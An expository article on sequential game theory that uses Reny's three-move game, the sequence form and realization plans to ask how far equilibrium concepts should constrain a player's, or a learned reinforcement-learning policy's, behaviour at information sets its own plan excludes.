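# How far equilibrium should constrain a learned policy at states its own plan never reaches

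## Game trees, plans and the two kinds of unreached state

A sequential game is a mathematical model in which several players act one after another and each player's result depends on the whole course of play. Chess and poker are examples. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation where it might have to move. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy.

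A strategy in this sense includes instructions for many more situations than any single play of the game will reach. Some instructions apply only if another player does something unexpected. Others apply only in situations that cannot arise if the player follows the strategy's own earlier instructions. Game theorists disagree about whether an equilibrium should constrain this second kind. The question also matters for policies learned through reinforcement learning, because such a policy will produce an action in any situation it is put in, including those its own choices would have avoided.

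### The tree and what players know

The usual model of a sequential game is the extensive form. A history is the sequence of actions taken so far, and the histories form a tree whose root is the empty sequence, before anyone has moved. When a history ends the game, each player receives a payoff, a number representing how much the player likes that ending. At every other history, either a player moves or chance does, as when someone deals cards.

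*Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria* (Reny, 1992) uses a game with three decisions, and *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) returns to it. Player 1 can stop (D1), which gives both players a payoff of 2, or continue (A1). Player 2 can then stop (D2), which gives both players 1, or continue (A2). If both continue, player 1 chooses again, between D1′, which gives both players 0, and A1′, which gives both players 3.

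```
Player 1 --A1--> Player 2 --A2--> Player 1 --A1'--> (3, 3)
   |                |                |
   D1               D2               D1'
   |                |                |
 (2, 2)           (1, 1)           (0, 0)
```

The two players in this game receive equal payoffs at every ending, so their interests never conflict. Any bad outcome results from what one player expects the other to do.

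Both players in Reny's game see every earlier move. Poker players don't, and the extensive form represents this with information sets. An information set is a group of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must choose the same way at all of them. For example, a poker player who holds two kings and faces a raise makes one decision, whatever hands the opponent might hold. In Reny's game, each information set contains a single history. Player 1 has two information sets, one at the start and one after A1 and A2, and player 2 has one.

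Nearly all of the theory assumes perfect recall. *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) defines it using a player's record of experience, which lists in order the information sets the player has met along a history and the actions it took at them. A game has perfect recall if any two histories in the same information set give the player the same record. The condition goes back to the mathematician Harold Kuhn, who in 1953 explained it as the rules allowing each player to "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices" (quoted in Foo and Schipper, 2025, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*).

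### Strategies and plans

A pure strategy names one action at each of the player's information sets. Player 1 in Reny's game has two information sets with two actions each, and so has four pure strategies: (D1, D1′), (D1, A1′), (A1, D1′) and (A1, A1′). The first two include an instruction for the second information set even though the player stops at the first. *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a game theory textbook, defines a strategy to include instructions even at histories inconsistent with the plan itself.

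Those extra instructions don't affect play as long as the player follows the strategy. The textbook proves that two pure strategies lead to the same ending, whatever the other players do, exactly when they leave the same histories open and choose the same actions there. The number of interchangeable versions of a strategy is the product of the numbers of actions the player has at the histories it rules out. If player 1 stops at once, there are two versions. A strategy that rules out ten two-way choices has 1,024 versions, all indistinguishable in play.

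If we treat all the versions as one object and drop the surplus instructions, we are left with the player's plan, which is what the strategy prescribes at the information sets that its own earlier choices do not rule out. Some game theorists call this reduced object a "plan of action". *Sequential Games* does not use that name, arguing that one sensible way of planning yields a full strategy.

In the textbook's example, Ann chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a coordination game with Bob. If she goes in, both pick B or S without seeing the other's choice, and Ann gets 3 if both pick B, 1 if both pick S, and nothing if they differ. Suppose she thinks Bob would pick B with probability q. Working backwards, she first works out what she would do inside. B is worth 3q to her and S is worth 1 − q, so B is better when q is above 1/4. She then compares going in with the sure 2, and goes in only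 if q is above 2/3. At q = 1/2 this procedure gives "stay out, and pick B if inside". She worked out the choice of B in order to decide whether to go in, and having decided to stay out, she never uses it. Ann could also reason forwards. The most she can expect from going in is 1.5, which is less than 2, so she stays out and doesn't need to decide what she would do inside. The textbook accepts both as rational planning, which seems right, because the arithmetic is the same and only the amount that Ann writes down differs.

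### Randomizing, and Kuhn's theorem

Players can also randomize, in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player draws a complete pure strategy at random before the game starts and then follows it. With a behaviour strategy, the player has a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set and draws a new action from it whenever they reach that set.

A mixed strategy may have no equivalent behaviour strategy if players forget. For example, a player who chooses left or right twice, and no longer remembers the first choice at the second, can toss one coin beforehand and go left twice or right twice, each half the time. Separate draws at the two choices cannot produce that pattern, since they would sometimes give left and then right. Kuhn's theorem shows that forgetting is the only obstacle. As Foo and Schipper state it, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed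 strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point of the tree with the same probabilities. Textbooks mostly give only the direction from perfect recall to equivalence, though Kuhn proved both. Dilmé uses a simpler form of the theorem, that mixed and behaviour strategies can generate exactly the same outcomes, where an outcome is a probability distribution over endings.

How a mixed strategy converts to a behavior strategy matters for unreached states. The probability of an action at an information set is the share of the mixed strategy's weight on pure strategies that can reach the set that goes to those choosing the action. Suppose player 1 puts weight 1/2 on (A1, A1′), 1/4 on (A1, D1′) and 1/4 on (D1, A1′). The probability of continuing at the start is 3/4. Only the two strategies that begin with A1 can reach the second information set, so the probability of A1′ there is 1/2 divided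 by 3/4, or 2/3. If player 2 continues, play ends at (3, 3) with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as under the mixed strategy.

If all the weight is on the two strategies that begin with D1, no pure strategy in the mixture can reach the second information set, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The behaviour strategy must by definition assign a probability there, but any probability keeps it equivalent to the mixture.

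### A learned policy is a behaviour strategy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that takes what an agent has observed and returns a probability for each available action. In games with hidden information, this is the same mathematical object as a behaviour strategy, as *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) also defines a policy as a map from every information set to a distribution over actions. It identifies an information set with the full sequence of observations and actions so far, which builds in perfect recall. A policy that reads only the latest observation may lack perfect recall. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the distribution also depends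 on a vector of model parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The parameters affect how one should read the surplus entries. *Sequential Games* distinguishes two interpretations of a strategy, as a complete description of how the player would behave given any information and as a plan in the player's mind. For Ann the two can differ, because she may never have thought about what she would do inside. A neural network with fixed parameters, however, returns a distribution when given the observations that belong to any information set, even one that its own earlier choices rule out. So there is always a fact about what a learned policy would do at a state it rules out, but this doesn't settle whether its behavior there ought to satisfy any standard.

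### Splitting the probability of getting there

The probability that play passes through a given history is the product of the probabilities of all the actions along it. Writing $\beta$ for the behaviour strategies of all players together, with chance's fixed probabilities included, and $a_1,\dots,a_K$ for the actions that make up the history $h$, Cao and Dang's formula is

$$\omega(h\mid\beta)=\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\beta(a_{k+1}\mid a_1,\dots,a_k).$$

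For any player $i$, we can group the factors of $\omega(h\mid\beta)$ by who contributes them. Let $x_i(h)$ be the product of the probabilities of player $i$'s own actions, and $x_{-i}(h)$ the product of the factors from the other players and chance. Then $\omega(h\mid\beta)=x_i(h)\,x_{-i}(h)$.

Perfect recall makes this split carry over to information sets. All histories in one of player $i$'s information sets $I$ share the same record of $i$'s experience, so they contain the same actions by $i$ at the same earlier information sets, and $x_i$ takes a single value across the set. The probability of reaching it is therefore

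$$\Pr(I)=x_i(I)\sum_{h\in I}x_{-i}(h).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) uses the own factor $x_i(I)$ under the name "realization-probability", a term from Bernhard von Stengel's work of 1996. (A realization plan is a list of these weights, one for each sequence of the player's own actions.)

An information set is on path if its reach probability is positive, and off path if it is zero. Either factor in that probability can make it zero, and it matters here which one does. If the own factor is positive and the other factor is zero, the player's strategy allows the information set: play would get there if the others and chance acted suitably. If the own factor is zero, the strategy excludes it, and nothing anyone else does can bring play there. "Allowed" and "excluded" always refer to the strategy of the player who moves at the set. Reny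 calls an allowed set "relevant", while Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, refers to the sets that a strategy allows, as the textbook does.

Reny's game contains all the cases at once. Let player 1 choose D1 at the start and let player 2's strategy be D2:

| Status of the information set | Own factor | Factor of the others and chance | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
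| On path | positive | positive | player 1's first move |
| Off path, allowed | positive | zero | player 2's move |
| Off path, excluded | zero | zero or positive | player 1's second move |

Player 2 has no earlier action, so its own factor is 1, and the only reason it does not move is that player 1 stops. Player 1's stopping also puts player 1's own second move out of reach, and would still do so if player 2 switched from D2 to A2.

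The boundary is less sharp for learned policies than the table suggests. Policy networks commonly end in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities that are all above zero. Strictly speaking, such a policy excludes nothing and only makes some own factors extremely small.

Writers often use "off path" for both allowed and excluded sets, which obscures the disagreement. In the textbook's entry game, a firm decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 0, or acquiesces, which gives each of them 1. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. When the firm stays out for fear of a fight, the incumbent's decision is off path, but it is also allowed, since the incumbent has not yet moved. The usual complaint is that fighting would be an empty threat, because an incumbent that faced entry would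 do better to acquiesce. Reny's weaker requirement supports this complaint as fully as the stronger ones do.

The current dispute is mainly about excluded sets, the information sets that a player's own strategy rules out. In Cao and Dang's account, Nash equilibrium requires an optimal continuation only at information sets that play reaches under all players' strategies. Reny's weak sequential rationality requires one wherever the player's own strategy can lead, and the sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) requires one at every information set, including excluded ones.

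### Two equilibria and an unused instruction

A Nash equilibrium, to define it properly, is a combination of strategies in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Expected payoff here is the sum over all endings of the payoff times the probability of that ending, so whatever has probability zero drops out. Setting player 1's four pure strategies against player 2's two gives the following payoffs, with player 1's first:

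| | D2 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1, D1′ | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| D1, A1′ | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A1, D1′ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A1, A1′ | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Dilmé notes that the game has two Nash outcomes. In one, both players continue throughout and get 3. In the other, player 1 stops at once and both get 2. The second is an equilibrium because player 1 would get only 1 if it continued and player 2 played D2, and player 2, who never gets to move, loses nothing by having D2 as its strategy. Player 1 still has no reason to continue if player 2 stops with probability r of at least 1/2, because the best it can get from continuing is r + 3(1 − r), which is then no more than 2.

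The first two rows of the table are identical. Once player 1 stops, its payoff is the same whether its strategy lists D1′ or A1′ for the second move, so the Nash condition cannot distinguish the two strategies.

Reasoning backward from the last move separates them. There, player 1 gets 3 from A1′ and 0 otherwise, so player 1 should choose A1′. Expecting that, player 2 should continue for 3 rather than stop for 1, and player 1 should therefore continue at the start. Stopping at once is thus not a subgame perfect outcome, meaning one produced by strategies that form an equilibrium in every part of the game that can stand as a game of its own.

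Player 2's readiness to stop sustains the outcome D1, and that readiness depends on what player 2 would expect if it ever had to move. It would then have seen something to which it had assigned probability zero. The ordinary rules for updating beliefs don't determine what it should believe in that case, and in *Sequential Games* the player forms new beliefs from scratch. Suppose player 2 now thinks that player 1 would choose A1′ with probability p. Continuing is worth 3p and stopping is worth 1, so player 2 stops if p is below 1/3 and continues if it is above. Its choice therefore depends on how it expects player 1 to behave at an information set that player 1's own strategy excludes. Siniscalchi, following Reny, takes optimality at such a set to describe what the other players believe about player 1, not any part of player 1's own decision-making.

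Once player 1 stops, it collects 2 whatever its strategy lists for the second move. Must the strategy still list A1′ there? If it lists D1′ instead, does that affect player 1, who will never carry out the instruction, or player 2, who would have to guess what it is?

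## The view that a plan need say nothing about states it excludes

One answer is that player 1's strategy need not specify anything at the states it excludes. The sequence form, a way of writing down games that makes equilibria much easier to compute, works this way. It describes a player by the probability the player puts on each sequence of its own actions. A player who stops at once has no probability left to divide among later actions.

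Romanovskii published the central idea in 1962, and Reinhard Selten in 1988 and Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo in 1992 arrived at it independently. According to the history in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2025), Koller and Megiddo's algorithm still involved exponentially many constraints. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) introduced the compact version, which describes a game with linear instead of exponential complexity.

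### Sequences and their weights

A sequence is the list of one player's own actions along some history. Player 1 in Reny's game has five sequences: ∅ (the empty sequence), D1, A1, A1D1′ and A1A1′. Player 2 has three: ∅, D2 and A2. Under perfect recall, all the histories in an information set $I$ contain the same sequence of the mover's actions, written $\sigma_I$. Every nonempty sequence of a player is $\sigma_I$ followed by one action at $I$, for some information set $I$ where that player moves, so a player has one sequence for each of its actions, plus the empty one.

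A realization plan $x$ gives each sequence a weight, namely the product of the player's own probabilities along it. The weight of $\sigma_I$ is the own factor $x_i(I)$ in the probability of reaching $I$. Three conditions define a valid plan:

$$x(\emptyset)=1,\qquad \sum_{a\in A(I)}x(\sigma_I a)=x(\sigma_I)\ \text{ for every } I,\qquad x\ge 0.$$

Here $A(I)$ is the set of actions at $I$. Whatever weight arrives at an information set, the player divides it among the actions there. For player 1 in Reny's game this means x(D1) + x(A1) = 1 and x(A1D1′) + x(A1A1′) = x(A1). Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, write the equations compactly as $Ex=e$, where $E$ contains only the numbers −1, 0 and 1. With the sequences in the order given above,

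$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\-1&1&1&0&0\\0&0&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad e=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Using sequences has little benefit in a game with four pure strategies, but the benefit grows with the size of the game. Suppose a player receives one of 20 cards, looks at it, and either bets or folds. A pure strategy specifies an action for every card, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pure strategies. There are only 41 sequences, counting a bet and a fold for each card and the empty sequence.

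Another way to economize is to merge all pure strategies that differ only at information sets they exclude. Each merged group is a reduced strategy, which is a plan without randomization. Player 1 in Reny's game has three: D1, (A1, D1′) and (A1, A1′). But merging helps only where one decision can rule out another. The card player's decisions never rule each other out, because the deal determines which of them comes up, so all 1,048,576 strategies remain. If the player instead faces 20 stop-or-continue choices in a row, merging leaves 21 strategies (stop at one of the 20 points, or never).

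| Player's decisions | Pure strategies | Reduced strategies | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in Reny's game | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 two-way choices in a row | 1,048,576 | 21 | 41 |
| 20 two-way choices in parallel | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 41 |

Real games mix the two patterns, and Hou and colleagues point out that the reduced form still grows exponentially. *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, by von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, reports computational experiments in which only the sequence form remained workable for larger games.

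The sequence form leaves the number of reduced strategies unchanged. The valid realization plans form a polytope, a region with flat faces, whose corners are the reduced strategies. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, note that such a polytope generally has exponentially many corners. The card player's polytope has over a million, but 41 weights and 21 equations describe it, and an algorithm can work with those without listing the corners.

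### Payoffs and the linear program

Let a be the probability that player 1 continues at the start of Reny's game, b the probability that player 2 continues, and t the probability that player 1 continues at its second move. Each player's expected payoff is

$$2(1-a)+a(1-b)+3abt.$$

The awkward part is the product of a and t. Player 1 controls both, so its payoff isn't linear in its own choices. The sequence form makes that product a variable in its own right, x(A1A1′). Writing y for player 2's realization plan, the payoff becomes

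2x(D1) + x(A1)y(D2) + 3x(A1A1′)y(A2).

This is linear in x for a fixed y, and in y for a fixed x. The same holds for any two-player game with perfect recall. The matrix $U$ has an entry for each pair of sequences, one from each player. If the pair leads to one or more endings, the entry is the sum over those endings of player 1's payoff times the probability of any chance moves on the way. Otherwise it is zero. Player 1's expected payoff is the bilinear form $x^\top Uy$.

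In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, player 1 can look for the plan with the best guarantee. Once $x$ is fixed, the opponent faces a linear program, the problem of minimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints: choose $y$ to make $x^\top Uy$ as small as possible, subject to $Fy=f$ and $y\ge0$, player 2's version of the plan equations. Every linear program has a dual, a maximization problem with the same optimal value. Substituting the dual for the opponent's minimization leaves a single program, which Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel published in 1994:

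$$\max_{x,q}\ q_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad F^\top q\le U^\top x,\quad Ex=e,\quad x\ge0.$$

The new variables are $q_0$, the guarantee, and one $q_I$ for each of the opponent's information sets. At the optimum, $q_I$ can be read as the payoff the opponent can hold player 1 to from $I$ onward, multiplied by the probability that player 1 and chance contribute to reaching $I$.

To see the program at work, keep player 1's payoffs in Reny's game and let player 2 receive their negatives. Player 2 has one information set, and the constraints are

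- $q_0\le$ 2x(D1) $+\,q_I$,
- $q_I\le$ x(A1), because player 2 could choose D2,
- $q_I\le$ 3x(A1A1′), because player 2 could choose A2.

So $q_0$ is at most 2x(D1) + x(A1), which equals 2 − x(A1). Player 1 therefore does best by setting x(A1) to zero, which means stopping at once and collecting 2. Every weight on a sequence that starts with A1 is then zero, and the program has nothing further to determine about player 1.

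Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel followed in 1996 with a linear complementarity program for games that aren't zero-sum. It adds conditions requiring at least one quantity in certain pairs to be zero. Miltersen and Sørensen describe the program as having roughly as many variables and constraints as the game has information sets.

### Zero divided by zero

A program that plays the game needs action probabilities, and these are ratios of weights. The probability of action $a$ at $I$ is the weight of the sequence ending in $a$ divided by the weight of its parent:

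$$\beta(a\mid I)=\frac{x(\sigma_I a)}{x(\sigma_I)}.$$

This is the same share that the conversion from mixed strategies gave, and it is undefined in the same place. If the plan is D1, its weights are 1 for ∅ and D1, and 0 for A1, A1D1′ and A1A1′, so the ratio at the second move is 0/0.

Any value of t from 0 to 1 is compatible with those weights, so infinitely many behaviour strategies share the plan D1. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality*, list this among the drawbacks of the sequence form. Miltersen and Sørensen instead use a "behavior plan", which has probabilities only at the information sets that the plan itself can reach. These plans correspond one-to-one with realization plans. On their account, a realization plan captures the whole behaviour plan and lacks only the probabilities that a full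 strategy would add at the other information sets.

Converting a mixed strategy to a realization plan also discards any correlation between decisions at different cards. Suppose one card player tosses a coin before the deal to decide whether to bet on every card or fold every card. Another tosses a coin after the deal to decide whether to bet or fold. Their realization plans are identical, with weight 1/2 on each bet and each fold. The first player's decisions are perfectly correlated across cards, but each play of the game reaches only one of those decisions, so no play can reveal the difference.

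### What Nash equilibrium does constrain

So far, the blank is a fact about notation. The information sets a plan leaves blank are not the same as the unreached ones where Nash equilibrium leaves behaviour unrestricted.

Every inequality in the definition of Nash equilibrium compares expected payoffs, and a player's strategy affects expected payoffs only through its realization plan. Two strategies with the same plan, which can differ only at the information sets it excludes, are therefore interchangeable in any Nash equilibrium, because swapping them changes no player's payoff or incentive to deviate. In Reny's original game, where the players' payoffs are equal, t can take any value when player 1 stops.

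Player 2's move is also off path in that equilibrium, but player 2's own choices don't exclude it, and its plan has an entry there, y(D2). Nash equilibrium does restrict this entry, because player 1 would do better to continue if player 2 stopped with probability below 1/2. The Nash equilibria in which player 1 stops for certain are therefore exactly the combinations of any t between 0 and 1 with any y(D2) between 1/2 and 1.

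Nash equilibrium requires an optimal continuation only at sets that play reaches, but it still restricts player 2's unused choice. This is because play reaches player 1's first decision, and stopping is optimal there only if continuing would turn out badly enough for player 1. Player 2's choice therefore has to be a sufficient deterrent. It need not be a sensible choice for player 2, who gets 2 whatever it would have done, because player 1 stops.

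A larger example from Cao and Dang shows how uneven the restrictions can be. Player 1 chooses A or B. After A, player 2 chooses either L, which ends the game, or R, which lets player 1 choose between a and b. Player 3 chooses N or Y after either B or b, without knowing which was played.

In one family of equilibria, player 1 chooses B, player 3 chooses Y, and player 1 gets 3. Player 1's plan excludes its choice between a and b, and equilibrium doesn't constrain that choice. Player 2's move is also off path, but player 2's own plan allows it, and player 2 can choose R with probability at most 2/3. Otherwise player 1 would do better by choosing A and then b, which earns it 1 if player 2 chooses L and 4 if player 2 chooses R.

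In another family, player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses L. Player 1's second move is now at an allowed set, and only player 2's choice keeps play from reaching it. Nash equilibrium still puts no constraint on that move, because it isn't needed to deter player 2 from choosing R. Player 2 gets 3 from L and could get at most 4/3 from R whatever player 1 would do next, since player 3 chooses Y with probability at most 1/3 in this family.

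Nash equilibrium therefore never restricts what a player does at sets its own plan excludes. At sets the plan allows but play does not reach, it restricts the player only as far as needed to deter other players. It does not require the player to do well at either kind of set if play gets there.

There is a trap in checking all this. Suppose player 1's strategy is to stop, with D1′ as the surplus instruction, and player 2 would continue. Change player 1's first action alone and it gets 0 instead of 2. Change its second action alone and nothing happens. A test that varies one information set at a time therefore passes this strategy, even though player 1 could get 3 by changing both. Cao and Dang avoid the problem by introducing a second, auxiliary strategy. It contains a best continuation at each later information set, including excluded ones, and they test the player's earlier actions against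 that continuation. In Reny's game the auxiliary strategy has A1′ at the second move while the strategy under test may keep D1′. So somebody has to work out what would be optimal at the excluded set in order to verify the equilibrium, but the equilibrium strategy doesn't have to contain the result. (This is Ann's situation over again, with the calculation moved from the player to the analyst.)

The sequence form avoids the trap because a plan that puts all its weight on D1 has no entry for player 1's second move, so there is no D1′ to remove first. If player 1 shifts a small weight s from D1 to A1A1′ while player 2 continues, player 1's payoff rises linearly, as 2 + s. For any positive s, the plan has A1′ at the second move with certainty.

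### The case for leaving the entries blank

If a player will follow its plan from the start of the game, the argument for leaving the plan blank at states it excludes is hard to fault. The payoff the player expects before anyone moves, called the ex ante value, is $x^\top Uy$, and the blank entries do not appear in it.

The argument is stronger in zero-sum games. A plan's guarantee is the smallest value of $x^\top Uy$ over all the opponent's plans, which depends on $x$ alone. The guarantee holds against any opponent, even one who has read the completed strategy, including the moves filled in at excluded sets. The opponent can't exploit a bad move at an excluded set because they can't bring play there. In the zero-sum version of Reny's game, player 1 stops and gets 2 for every value of t.

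The view also has a philosophical version. According to Hou and colleagues, Kohlberg and Mertens held that the reduced normal form (the table of payoffs for reduced strategies) contains all the information a decision-maker needs. If they are right, a demand about excluded sets concerns something irrelevant to the decision.

The argument still holds approximately when the plan only almost excludes a state. If player 1 means to stop but continues with a small probability a, then changing t from 0 to 1 changes its expected payoff by 3ab, which is at most 0.003 when a is one in a thousand. A learned policy whose softmax layer gives every action some probability therefore loses very little ex ante from bad behaviour at a set it almost excludes, unless the stakes there are large. The loss is a probability times a difference in payoffs, and that difference can be arbitrarily large.

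One well-known complaint about equilibrium strategies in computer play doesn't apply to this view, though it may seem to. Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who computed such strategies with their software package GALA, noticed a strange possibility, which Miltersen and Sørensen quote. A player is sure of winning $1 against an optimal opponent, but the actual opponent blunders and gives the player a chance to win $10,000 immediately. A strategy that ignores this chance and keeps playing for the $1 still satisfies the definition of optimal.

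The zero-sum version of Reny's game has the same feature. Player 2's plan is optimal whenever y(D2) is at least 1/2, because that holds player 1 to 2. Suppose player 1 blunders by continuing, and would choose A1′ if it moved again. Player 2 could then choose D2 and lose only 1. With y(D2) at 1/2 it loses 2 on average, yet 1/2 and 1 are equally good solutions to the linear program. Player 2's move is at an allowed set, as is the $10,000 offer, so the plan already specifies what to do at both, but it specifies poor choices. Specifying moves at the states it excludes would not help. Miltersen and Sørensen propose to insist on undominated strategies, meaning those for which no alternative does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

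### When somebody has to fill them

The argument for leaving excluded states blank assumes that play begins at the root and that the player follows its plan. If player 1 instead starts at its second move, t = 0 earns it nothing and t = 1 earns it 3, even though the two strategies have the same plan and the same guarantee.

A subtler difficulty concerns the other players. To work out a payoff conditional on having reached an information set, one divides by the probability of getting there. Conditional on player 2's move, the expected payoff in Reny's original game is

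(x(A1)y(D2) + 3x(A1A1′)y(A2)) / x(A1),

which is 0/0 under the plan D1. Supply a value for t and the expression becomes y(D2) + 3t·y(A2), which is player 2's earlier comparison between 1 for stopping and 3t for continuing. Without t, player 2 has nothing to compare, even though its own plan allows this information set. Cao and Dang make the general point that the computational advantage of the sequence form vanishes once one needs conditional payoffs.

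This view works for a player deciding how to play. Its most serious limit is that it works much less well for anyone who has to predict what that player will do after unexpectedly reaching a state the plan excludes.

Anyone who turns a plan into a complete policy has to choose some behaviour wherever the ratio is 0/0. The algorithms of Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel do not compute any behaviour there. Researchers have used their zero-sum algorithm to build programs for two-player poker games with millions of information sets. Miltersen and Sørensen note that for a Nash equilibrium one can assign arbitrary behaviour at the information sets left out, and that solving the subgames separately yields a subgame perfect equilibrium. Their own algorithm gives every sequence a small positive weight, so no ratio is 0/0, and then shrinks the weights. Solvers based on regret minimization, which average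 many successive strategies, also produce 0/0 at any information set that none of those strategies allowed to be reached.

Take Reny's original game with player 1 stopping and player 2 ready to choose D2, and compare three ways of filling the gap:

| Rule for the blank entry | t | Player 2's payoff from continuing | Player 2's payoff from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first action listed, D1′ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
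| Make all actions equally likely | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Solve the last subgame | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All three completions are Nash equilibria with the same outcome and the same payoffs. Under the first rule, D2 is also what player 2 should do if it has to move. Under the second, D2 would lower player 2's payoff by half a point, and under the third by 2 points.

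## The view that a player must be rational only where its own plan can lead

To choose between stopping and continuing, player 2 needs a value for t, the chance that player 1 would continue at its second move. Reny's weak sequential rationality leaves t largely open because it requires nothing of a player at information sets that the player's own strategy rules out. Player 1's unused instruction for its second move can therefore be D1′, even though A1′ would give it a higher payoff.

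### The definition

An assessment combines a profile of behaviour strategies, β, with a belief system, μ, which gives each history in an information set a probability of being the one that has occurred. Player i's expected payoff from the information set I onward is

$$u_i(\beta,\mu\mid I)=\sum_{h\in I}\mu(h)\sum_{z}P_\beta(z\mid h)\,u_i(z),$$

where z runs over the endings that can follow h, and $P_\beta(z\mid h)$ is the probability of getting from h to z if everyone plays β. The assessment is sequentially rational at I if player i could not raise this payoff by switching to another strategy while the other strategies and μ stay fixed.

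Kreps and Wilson require a player to be rational at every information set, while Reny requires it only where the player's own factor, $x_i(I)$, is positive, meaning at the sets its own plan can reach. A weakly sequential equilibrium is an assessment that meets Reny's requirement and has consistent beliefs, which are roughly the beliefs Bayes' rule would give if every action had at least a tiny probability. Beliefs must be consistent even at the sets where Reny does not require rationality.

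Suppose player 1 stops in Reny's game, and player 2 would choose D2. Each information set contains one history, so μ assigns that history probability 1. Player 2's information set is allowed, so the choice there must be optimal, and D2 is optimal if player 2 expects D1′ with probability at least 2/3. Player 1's first move is also at an allowed set, and stopping is optimal there against D2. Player 1's second move is at an excluded set, so the definition doesn't require it to be optimal, and D1 remains an equilibrium outcome.

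The three requirements leave different combinations in which player 1 stops for certain:

| Requirement | Chance t of A1′ | Chance of D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | anything | at least 1/2 |
| Weakly sequential equilibrium | below 1/3 | 1 |
| Weakly sequential equilibrium | exactly 1/3 | at least 1/2 |
| Sequential equilibrium | none | none |

The exemption disappears if player 1 continues with any positive probability, because its second move is then at an allowed set and has to be A1′. Player 2 should therefore continue, and so player 1 should continue with certainty. A learned policy with a softmax layer gives every action positive probability, so for such a policy Reny's requirement is the same as Kreps and Wilson's. The exemption can apply to it only if we treat very small own factors as zero.

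As Dilmé notes, the two requirements also coincide in any game where each player moves at most once along any history, because no player then has a later move of its own to rule out.

As with Nash equilibrium, checking the definition one move at a time can miss a profitable change to two moves. Reny proved that a weakly sequential equilibrium always exists by relying on Selten's proof that a normal-form perfect equilibrium exists. Cao and Dang give a direct proof. They again add an auxiliary strategy so that the check doesn't miss such changes. They then approximate the equilibrium using two small positive parameters, shrinking one to zero and then the other. Their method can be used by hand to find all the weakly sequential equilibria of small games. For other games, it gives a numerical procedure that follows a smooth path to one of them. They also note that Siniscalchi's structural rationality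 implies Reny's condition.

### Why a departure might change expectations

Reny was motivated by the difficulty of justifying optimal play in parts of a game that players can reach only after somebody has failed to play optimally. Suppose both players expect player 1 to stop, and expect player 2 to stop if it ever gets to move. Player 1 would then get one point less by continuing than by stopping, so if it continues, it has done something that a rational player with those expectations would not do.

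In a sequential equilibrium, player 2 still expects player 1 to play optimally after player 1 deviates. Cao and Dang report that Reny criticized this "inference assumption" because a deviation gives the other players no reason to expect the deviator to play optimally later. In a passage that Dilmé quotes, Reny says player 2 may believe that player 1 is "crazy" and would make the bad choice if it got the chance.

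This is why a player is exempt from being rational only at states its own plan rules out. Suppose a firm unexpectedly enters a market. The incumbent hasn't acted yet, so the entry is not evidence about whether the incumbent is rational, though it may be evidence about the firm. The firm should still expect the incumbent to respond sensibly. Reny assumes here that players depart from their strategies independently, so one player's departure is not evidence about another.

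Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, raises the same problem by imagining a book called "Theory of Games" that anyone could consult in any strategic situation. He asks whether the book could ever contain strategies other than those of backward induction. It would need advice for a reader whose opponent has just ignored the book, and it isn't obvious that this reader should assume the opponent will follow it from now on.

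### Whose expectation the entry records

If player 1 is going to stop, it is unclear what the entry D1′ describes. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that game theorists use strategies in a way that doesn't fit their usual interpretation. On his reading, an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan of action and the considerations that make it optimal.

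Player 1 plans to stop. Stopping is optimal because player 2, expecting D1′, would stop too. The entry therefore describes what player 2 expects of player 1, and player 1 need not intend to choose D1′. The payoffs fit this reading, since t matters only to player 2 once player 1 stops. So requiring t to be optimal for player 1 means requiring player 2 to believe that player 1 would play optimally, and Reny thinks player 2 has no reason to believe this.

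*Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) objects that this turns a strategy profile into a mixture of actions and beliefs. It also forces all the other players to share one expectation about each unreached choice, because the profile has only one entry for it. In a three-player game from the paper, player 1 chooses a, expecting that player 3 would choose L, and player 2 chooses A, expecting that player 3 would choose R. Each choice is sensible given that player's expectation. Player 3 never moves, so neither finds out who was wrong. Yet no Nash equilibrium produces this play, since a single strategy for player 3 cannot match both expectations.

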